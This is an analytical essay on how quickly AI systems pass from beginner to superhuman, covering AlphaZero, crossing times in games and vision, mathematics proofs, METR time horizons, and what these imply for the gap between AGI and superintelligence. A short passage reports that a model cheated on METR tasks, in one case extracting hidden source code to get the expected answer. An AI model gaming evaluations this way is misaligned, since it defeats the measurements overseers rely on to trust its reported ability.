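The quickest rise in chess strength came from an engine that used almost none of this accumulated programming. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone, without human games, an opening book or chess advice from its designers.

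The program is built around a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. During training, the program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search of 800 simulations before each move. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Training also brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results of the games. The improved network then makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

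AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so AlphaZero must have passed through the whole range of human skill in less than four hours. The full training run took nine hours and 44 million games. The fully trained program then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but they ran on very different hardware, so the match did not compare them at equal computing power.

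The drop from 21 years to four hours is dramatic, but the four hours include none of the preparation. The run used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. One of the older chips would have needed more than two years to generate the games played before AlphaZero overtook Stockfish. No one could have bought that much computing power in the 1980s or 1990s.

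The ideas also took decades to develop. Silver and colleagues list earlier chess programs that learned to evaluate positions. NeuroChess (1995) won only 13% of its games against a standard program. KnightCap reached master level by 2000, Giraffe played like an international master in 2015, and DeepChess reached grandmaster strength in 2016. AlphaZero adapted a Go program that DeepMind had published only months before. Counting from NeuroChess, learning programs took 22 years to become superhuman, about as long as the older kind.

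The 21-year figure reflects how slowly hardware and ideas arrived, which kept engines at each level for years. Once both were available, AlphaZero went through every level in four hours of training, so nothing about human-level chess forces a program to spend years there. The gap between AGI and superintelligence could be similarly short if the hardware and methods for something much better already exist when the first AGI appears. But if superintelligence needs inventions that nobody has made, AlphaZero's training time is a poor guide to how long the gap will last.

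AlphaZero also had an unusually easy subject to practise, because it could play millions of games at almost no risk and the rules determined exactly who had won. Much of what people do has no comparable simulator or clear score. Even among board games, training time depends heavily on the size of the problem. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained a similar program to near-perfect play at Hex on a small 9 × 9 board in about three hours on one graphics card, but the time needed grew roughly exponentially with board size.

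### Converting chess years into growth in computing

If hardware and software set the pace in chess, growth in effective compute is a more useful measure than the number of years. We can estimate how much effective compute grew over the 21 years from the Novag Super Constellation in 1984 to Shredder 9 in 2005, and then how long the same growth would take today. The estimate below is an illustration and not a forecast.

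A fair estimate is that Shredder 9's hardware was between 1,000 and about 30,000 times faster than the Super Constellation's. Its processor ran at 1200 MHz rather than 4 MHz, which is 300 times faster, and also did more work in each cycle. Hippke's benchmarks allow a rough correction for this. With Stockfish 8, a 33 MHz 386 examined 1,000 positions a second, and speeds for similar chips suggest 300,000 to 400,000 for the one that ran Shredder. The 386's clock was eight times faster than the Super Constellation's, which implies total growth of at least 2,400-fold, and perhaps ten times more if the 386 also did much more per cycle. The 38% annual growth that Thompson and colleagues found would give slightly under 1,000-fold.

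Grace found that software gains were 50–100% as large as hardware gains across the six fields she studied. Applying that ratio to chess on the same logarithmic scale adds 1.5 to 4.5 factors of ten.

In total, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 9 factors of ten, with a middle estimate of 6.5. As a rough check, Shredder 9 was rated 1,190 points above the Super Constellation. At 200 to 242 points per factor of ten, that gap implies growth of about 5 to 6 factors of ten.

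Genewein and colleagues estimate that growth is now tenfold a year, so each factor of ten takes one year. At threefold a year, each would take about 2.1 years, since log₁₀(3) is about 0.477. Growth would be threefold if, for example, hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year but spending stopped rising and algorithms improved only twofold a year.

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
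|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute, 1984–2005 (factors of ten) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Years at tenfold a year | 4.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Years at threefold a year | 9 | 14 | 19 |

On the middle estimate, the effective compute behind chess doubled about once a year, growing by 6.5 orders of magnitude in 21 years. At AI's current pace, the same growth would take six or seven years. Most of the difference comes from spending and algorithms. AI companies have been multiplying their hardware budgets by about 2.5 every year, while the prices of home chess computers did not rise that fast. Without the growth in spending, the same increase in effective compute would take ten years.

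The 21 years may also be the wrong interval to convert, because the gap between AGI and superintelligence more closely matches the 46 years engines took to go from an average tournament player's level to a 400-point lead over the best human. If effective compute grew at the same rate throughout, it increased by about 14 factors of ten over those 46 years. The same increase would take 14 years at tenfold a year and 30 at threefold, if growth could continue that long. The conversion makes the chess precedent much shorter, but it does not rule out a gap of decades.

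The largest weakness of the conversion is that it equates computing used during play with computing used for training. The chess figures describe computing during play, and engines of that period did little or no training, while much of the growth in AI computing has gone into training models. The two kinds of computing can partly replace each other. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites Jones's finding that a program for Hex can make up for less training with more computing during play, at a predictable rate. But nobody has shown that the rate for Hex applies to chess engines of the 1980s or to general AI.

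The calculation also multiplies hardware and software as if each could grow without the other, which the experiments on old engines give good reason to doubt. Chess is also only one task, and a reader of Christiano's post objected that people choose to study it because its record is long and steady, while problems that computers solve suddenly leave no such record. If so, progress in chess was slower than is typical. But general intelligence could also need far more than 6.5 factors of ten to get from an ordinary level to a vastly superhuman one, and we can't work out how many from the chess data.

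## How long other abilities took to pass from beginner to superhuman

AI Impacts counted the years from beginner to superhuman for several other abilities, as it did for chess. The times range from three years for recognising objects in photographs to about 38 for English draughts, compared with 49 for chess. Times of around two decades or more are common, so chess does not look like an outlier. But most of the slow cases are games, and several of the dates are less certain than those for chess.

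### The cases

The poker dates below come from a separate project that AI Impacts prompted. The backgammon figure is a rough one from Grace, who gave no dates for it.

| Ability | Start of the count | End of the count | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Arthur Samuel's program appears on television (1956) | Chinook draws six games with the world champion (1994) | about 38 |
| Go | Programs already better than beginners (by 1987) | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player (2017) | over 30 |
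| StarCraft | Programs can beat a new player (1998) | AlphaStar beats a strong professional (2018) | about 21 |
| Backgammon | – | – | about 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | First algorithm, already close to expert level (1996) | Google's algorithm matches eight specialists (2016) | 20 |
| Limit hold 'em poker | Loki plays better than average (1997) | Cepheus is unbeatable (2015) | 18 |
| ImageNet photographs | AlexNet beats the median of five volunteers (2012) | A Microsoft network beats a trained annotator (2015) | 3 |

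The start date for Go is only an upper limit. Early Go programs did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. The end date is more certain. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in a three-game match in May 2017. By October DeepMind had a version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that the October version would have won most games against Ke Jie if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against him, which is likely given that it had just beaten him in the match.

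Nobody seems to have recorded how well Samuel's draughts program played in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that it played at beginner level, partly from a story that IBM's share price rose by fifteen points after the company showed the program to its shareholders. The program was certainly past the beginner stage by 1962, when it won a game against Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. Counting from that game to 1994 would still give 32 years. Marion Tinsley beat Chinook by four wins to two in 1992, with 33 draws, and withdrew from their 1994 match because of illness after six draws, so 1994 marks rough equality rather than a clear lead for Chinook.

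StarCraft is a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts from the game's release to the 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over the professional player MaNa. The count starts at the release because people who write StarCraft programs thought a program could have beaten a novice from the beginning. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings, so the win put AlphaStar at a high professional level but did not show that it was superhuman. AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, so the count starts with one game and ends with another. The result matches the popular figure for chess only by coincidence.

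ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at the category of each one. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, and their median score was 81%, or a 19% error rate. AlexNet, a neural network, beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. Three years later, Microsoft's network reached 4.5%, beating the 5.1% of an annotator who had studied the categories. Hardly anyone practises this task, so we don't know how well a talented person could do it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses a wider range, from twice the annotator's error rate to half of it, and finds that AI took four years to cross it.

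Even the claim that AI beat humans on ImageNet in 2015 is disputable. Many human errors on ImageNet come from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog. Kolbeinn Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that accepted several labels per image and separated these fine distinctions from coarser ones. The median human then scored 99% and the best model 95%.

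Algorithms barely crossed the human range in detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from pictures of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares algorithms with ophthalmologists on sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they catch) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes they clear). The specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first algorithm, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it already caught more disease than the specialists but raised more false alarms. Google's algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4% in 2016. Johnson describes the interval as about ten years, although those dates are twenty years apart.

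One study in which AI matched specialists did not show that AI screening was consistently that good. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a test of seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images from American veterans. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders.

### From narrow skills to general ability

When Grace made her argument in 2015, she knew of only a few abilities that AI had taken from subhuman to superhuman in years instead of decades. The clearest were easy or narrow, such as arithmetic and simple board games. Machine translation and driving seemed to be moving through the human range gradually.

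Grace reasoned from narrow skills to general ability by imagining a system that combines many skills, each of which crosses the human range slowly and at its own time. The system's overall performance would probably not rise much faster than the individual skills. She also saw no reason why a more general method should improve faster than a narrow one. She concluded that AI would need some time to get from the least employable level to that of an AI researcher.

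When many skills cross the human range at different times, their average rises gradually over a long period. But AGI arrives partway through that rise, and we can't infer from the average crossing time how long the slowest skills will take after that. Grace's end point is also well below superintelligence, so her argument covers only the first part of the gap.

She pointed out two ways general AI might differ from chess and Go. Hardware may have driven most of the progress in those games, while better algorithms or more training data might drive progress in general AI. Human ways of thinking might also gain far more from extra hardware than chess programs do, as her estimate from brain size suggested.

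### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* contains the best-known case for a quick crossing of the human range. He writes that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line on which a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end. He reasons that the two humans' brains have the same design and the same parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while both differ far more in design from a chimp's. When he showed this line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

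The essay is about how much room there is above Einstein. It supports a prediction about speed only if we also assume that a small difference between two brains means a small amount of work for an engineer. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects that assumption with an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars, some are very slow because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's repair would make one of these fast, since nearly all the design work is already in it. Someone who has just built their first car, which is equally slow, might need two centuries to make it as fast as the repaired one.

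People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Every generation acquires harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people will always have slightly damaged versions of a good design. An AI at the level of a less able person would be the best design anyone had managed so far, rather than a damaged version of a better one.

I find this reply convincing against the argument from similar brains, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts that mutations would produce wide variation in ability whether or not intelligence is hard to improve, so the variation is weak evidence about AI progress in either direction. The paper does give some evidence that the range is wide. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the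 least productive ones. In one Putnam mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

Yudkowsky's line and Hofstadter's objection to it both depend on the assumption that minds can be ranked in a single order from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence sometimes need the same assumption, because without it no single quantity is growing. If abilities can't be ranked that way, the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein may differ greatly from task to task.

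### Why the human range might be wide

Scott Alexander, who wrote *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, had cited Go as support for Yudkowsky's argument before he saw Grace's data. He thought mutations could explain the differences between people, but not why those differences should look large compared with the difference between a person and a mouse.

He also suggests that human brains are built for things other than chess. He compares a person playing chess to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The calculator will be slow however fast the computer is. On this view, the human range at chess would start near zero, because beginners play about as badly as anyone can, and strong players have found a way to use more of the brain's real power.

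The timings of the other abilities partly fit this. StarCraft programs could match a beginner immediately, and draughts programs within ten years at most, but both then took decades to reach the level of the best players. In image recognition, which evolution has equipped everyone to do, AI needed at least 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to pass a trained one. Alexander gave up the idea because of driving, which also relies on abilities that evolution built, but his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

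AI's abilities might be uneven, as they were in driving. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but it coped badly with ice or animals on the road. A program can therefore seem to stay at a human level for years without being humanlike at any part of the task. Alexander accepted this but found it odd that such different strengths and weaknesses so often average out within the human range.

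He thought the best explanation was that the range really is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI reached the chimp's level after five years and kept gaining four points a year, it would need another 20 years to match the average person and 25 more to match Einstein.

He admits that his evidence for such a scale is thin. On one measure, which compares brain size with body size, mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The difference between humans and chimps (5) is larger than the difference between chimps and mice (2), but the ratio is smaller (3 compared with 5).

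Even if the range of human intelligence is wide, the whole gap may not be long. Alexander adds that if evolution took humans so far beyond chimps in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger. AI could then take a long time to get from the level of an average person to Einstein's, but quickly go far beyond it. He saw no sign of this in AI's record up to 2017, since each improvement to a chess engine had taken a lot of work.

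### Where the count starts

How long Go programs took to become superhuman depends on the starting point. From beginner level, they took over 30 years. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, beat an 11-year-old only with a head start of 11 stones, and 19 years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation. The interval is only six months if it starts in September 2015, when no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, and ends with AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee in March 2016.

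IBM's Watson beat the best *Jeopardy!* player in 2011, two or three years after AI reached the level of weaker champions. AI Impacts guesses that going from beginner level to beating the best player would have taken at least a decade.

As with chess, the longer counts better match the first part of the gap, because AGI starts far below professional level. But if AGI corresponds to a typical person who has trained at Go for a few years, part of the 30 years falls before AGI.

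Go programs seem to have crossed the second part of the gap, from the best human to far beyond, much faster than chess engines did. Within five months of the match against Ke Jie, DeepMind had improved AlphaGo by about 360 Elo points, the lead implied by 89 wins in 100 games. Chess engines took about eight years to get from just above the best human to a 400-point lead. The Go figure may be inflated, as ratings from matches between Stockfish versions were, but probably not by enough to account for most of the difference.

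Draughts and ImageNet can't be used to measure how long programs took to pass from beginner to superhuman. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw, which limits how far any program can pull ahead of a champion. About 6% of ImageNet's official labels are wrong, so a program that identified every image correctly would score lower than one that had learned the labellers' mistakes.

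### Few researchers and slow hardware

The 38 years for draughts include a long period when almost nobody worked on the problem. After Samuel's program beat Nealey, many people wrongly believed that computers had mastered the game, and most researchers turned to chess. A group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. It came second in the US championship the next year and took the world title in 1994, so the last and presumably hardest part of the range took five years of serious effort.

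Poker also had a small field, and most of the notable programs came from two universities, Alberta and Carnegie Mellon. Loki, the 1997 program, bet according to how likely it estimated its hand was to be the best, and took no account of how its opponents had been betting. Its successors added models of opponents, and then a method that plays through the game repeatedly and measures how much better each alternative choice would have done. In 2015, Cepheus used a version of that method to solve the form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2017, programs beat top professionals at the harder form, in which bet sizes are not fixed.

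Progress in other abilities depended on faster computers. AlexNet's success came from a deep neural network, and training one became practical only as graphics chips got faster. In Go, part of the sudden jump came from more powerful hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* reports that one match between people and programs in November 2014 used ordinary two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015. Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because the version that beat Ke Jie in 2017 ran on a single machine with Google's specialised chips, as a reader of Alexander's essay pointed out.

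### Whether later crossings were faster

At first sight, the time from beginner to superhuman has been getting much shorter. The two abilities that began this passage in the 1950s took 38 and 49 years. Go began some time before 1987 and took over 30 years. Three that began between 1996 and 1998 took 18 to 21 years, and ImageNet, which began in 2012, took three years.

Most of this pattern could come from how the list was compiled. It includes only abilities in which AI had gone from beginner to superhuman by about 2020, when AI Impacts did most of the work. An ability in which AI reached beginner level in 1998 could therefore be listed at 22 years at most, and one in which it did so in 2012 at no more than eight. Abilities that were taking longer, such as handling objects, are missing. One roboticist estimated that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in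 twenty years. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that robots still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

The list also leaves out abilities at which AI went from beginner to superhuman very quickly. Another of Alexander's readers remarked that nobody holds spreadsheet contests between people and computers, because people stage them only where both sides have a chance. If AI gets there in a month, there is no history of matches to count. We can't say whether the missing fast cases matter more than the missing slow ones.

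The dates when these crossings ended seem more informative than their lengths. AI became superhuman at five of these abilities between 2015 and 2018, though it had started on them anywhere from before 1987 to 2012. All five winning programs except the poker one used deep neural networks. A few shared inventions and much faster chips probably ended several long crossings at once. If so, the length of each crossing depends largely on how early people happened to start, and the eight abilities, counting chess, are far from eight independent pieces of evidence.

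Crossings from beginner to superhuman since then have mostly been quick. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI models went from poor scores to better-than-human ones within a short time on some recent tests. Margondai and colleagues put the usual interval at one to two years for well-defined tasks with checkable answers. They count from well below expert level, which may be far above a beginner, and a test written in 2023 is too new to show a ten-year crossing. But the models tested are general and pass human level in many abilities at once, which makes them closer to AGI than any program for draughts or Go.

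## How fast general models passed through human levels in mathematics and programming

Mathematics gives the clearest record of general AI models passing through human levels. In about five years, they went from roughly the level of a schoolchild to proving a conjecture that no one had been able to prove since 1859. Chess engines took 40 to 49 years to go from beginner to champion. Most of the models in this record are language models, which learn from text and can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. But they are still unreliable at some things people find easy, and people can draw opposite conclusions from that unevenness about the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

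### From school problems to famous conjectures

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested versions of GPT-3, an early language model, on school word problems. Their best system got about 55% right, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve got 60%. By March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 92% of such problems and, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), scored at the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test. By then, models had presumably passed the typical adult in school mathematics.

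The next level was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students in each country. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, a gold-medal result. These models worked from the questions in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limits. Some students still scored higher, including five with full marks.

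In 2026 models began to solve problems that nobody had solved. Genewein and colleagues list several such results, which they count among the things AI can do only with a great deal of money and computing power. One is an OpenAI proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in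 which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional shape that matches the sphere when creases are allowed also matches it without them. The model constructed shapes that match the sphere only with creases, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). It is less clear how much people steered this work.

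The table compares the two records. The levels correspond only roughly.

| Level | Chess | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner or child | 1957 | 2021 |
| Average tournament player, or typical adult | 1968 | by March 2023 |
| First wins against grandmasters, or olympiad gold | 1988 | July 2025 |
| Better than the champion, or a proof nobody had found | 1997–2006 | November 2026 |

Chess engines took 29 to 38 years to get from the average level to the last row, while general models took less than four in mathematics, which is about eight to ten times faster. Faster growth in effective compute explains part of the difference. If the effective compute behind chess engines grew at the average rate estimated earlier for 1984–2005, it grew by 9 to 12 factors of ten over those 29 to 38 years. At tenfold a year, AI's effective compute has grown by fewer than four factors of ten since March 2023.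 Mathematics needed only about a third as many factors of ten as chess, perhaps because AI companies made a special effort to train models on it.

The comparison overstates progress in mathematics, though, because a chess rating counts every loss, while a list of famous proofs leaves out the problems that the same models tried and failed to solve. Proving one great conjecture also doesn't make a model better than every mathematician at choosing problems or developing new theories. And Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the last row may partly reflect the strength of the team rather than of the model alone.

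### The length of task a model can complete

Programming has no rating that covers people and machines together. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take people to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

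METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results, which has this form:

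P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, a model would have an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The Elo formula has the same shape, with the opponent's rating in place of the logarithm of the task's length.

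A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than that. The people METR times are new to each project, and someone who knew the code would be quicker. A model succeeds about half the time on tasks near its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

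The figures below for Anthropic's Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| METR's estimate | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
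| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

Assuming a 40-hour working week, the horizon grew about 17-fold in 15 months, doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal reports the same doubling time from METR's latest update. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives longer doubling times for earlier periods, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

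These rates give a rough estimate of the distance to superintelligence. DeepMind's definition requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Ten thousand experts would put in about five million working weeks, which is 22 doublings from a horizon of one week. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little under seven years, and at the older rate of about seven months it would take 13 years. The main weakness of this estimate is that METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts, while a large group divides up most of its work. The horizon also describes software tasks at a 50% success rate, which is far from reliably outperforming a research field.

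### Why the horizon is getting hard to measure

Model capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that the tests have become too easy. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 failed so few that the 95% confidence interval for this length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

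Longer tasks are hard to make, and money alone doesn't solve the problem. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR researcher said that models seemed to have partly mastered one new set of tasks while its designers were still working on it. The November update adds much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete them.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs.

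The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. The check did not test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate.

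A tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some past growth in the time horizon overstates the improvement in ability. Difficulty rises much more regularly with task length above 30 minutes, where all recent progress has occurred.

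### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Models have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of university programming, yet they sometimes fail at elementary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), presents a test built from such tasks. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The team started from questions that at least one model had got wrong in four tries, and wrote variants of each with small changes, such as new names or a different layout. They kept only groups where at least three of four people had answered the original question correctly, and dropped those with ambiguous or faulty questions. The final test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

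The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, in which a model has to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and it got every answer right in 92.4% of the groups of sixteen answers. If its errors had fallen at random, the second figure would have been only 70%. It was higher because the errors were concentrated in a few questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

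These results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try. Each person answered each question only once, but someone who gets one question in eleven wrong would probably do badly at getting sixteen right in a row.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions. Models were most accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions and least accurate on pictures, the reverse of the order for people. More reasoning before answering also helped models much less with pictures. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high reasoning effort raised the strict score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 points on pictures.

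Vision is improving quickly, though. On questions about pictures, the strict score rose from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Fable 5.2, and from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, this weakness would not delay AGI or superintelligence for long.

### Why checkable work may advance faster

Weak judgment could be harder to fix. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that had no clear right answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Models did make some progress on the design task. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

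One likely reason for the difference is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, something scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the successful ones more likely. A program can score a proof or a piece of code in seconds, much as the rules of chess determined which side had won in AlphaZero's games. Scoring a research plan takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree or not know for years whether the plan was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have had the same speed-up.

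Automatic checking also helps after training, because it lets a model produce outstanding mathematics while it is still too unreliable for ordinary work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one, and Lean could be used to identify it. The same model would be useless at a job in which nobody could tell its rare good answers from the bad ones.

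Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models do far better on tests than in real work. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real tasks inside the company and 177 times Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that the difference has been growing.

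Critics suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. This objection has some force, because no model could reach 80% success if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives a more favourable picture, reporting that the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Even so, a model with a measured horizon of one week can't necessarily replace an employee for a week.

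### What uneven ability means for the gap

If AI takes a long time to match people at its weakest abilities, its strong ones will keep improving in the meantime. The first AGI would then be far better than people at mathematics, programming and much else. On this view, the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be short, because only the former weak points would still have to improve.

The gap between AGI and superintelligence would be shortest if the weak abilities all depended on a single missing technique, such as a way for models to keep learning from experience on the job. A company that found the technique could add it to models that already have superhuman speed and knowledge, and the resulting AGI might be superhuman overall almost at once. But new techniques usually start out weak and improve over several versions, so even then the gap seems more likely to last months than days.

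The opposing view is that the weakest abilities will delay superintelligence as well as AGI. Superintelligence has to be far better than people at virtually everything, including judgment. If judgment is hard to train because it is hard to score, there is no obvious reason for progress to speed up once AI reaches the level of a typical person. Progress might even slow down, because people would find it harder to grade work better than their own.

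Suppose eight of ten important abilities pass the typical human level by 2027 and are far superhuman by 2030, while the last two reach the typical level only in 2035. If AGI requires all ten, it arrives in 2035, and the gap lasts until the last two are far superhuman. That would take about four years if they improve as fast as mathematical ability did, and 46 if they improve as slowly as chess engines did between the average player's level and a 400-point lead over the best human. If AGI requires only most of the ten, it arrives in 2027, and the gap is about 12 or 54 years. Unevenness makes the gap longer under the looser definition because AGI arrives early, while superintelligence still requires the slowest abilities to become far superhuman.

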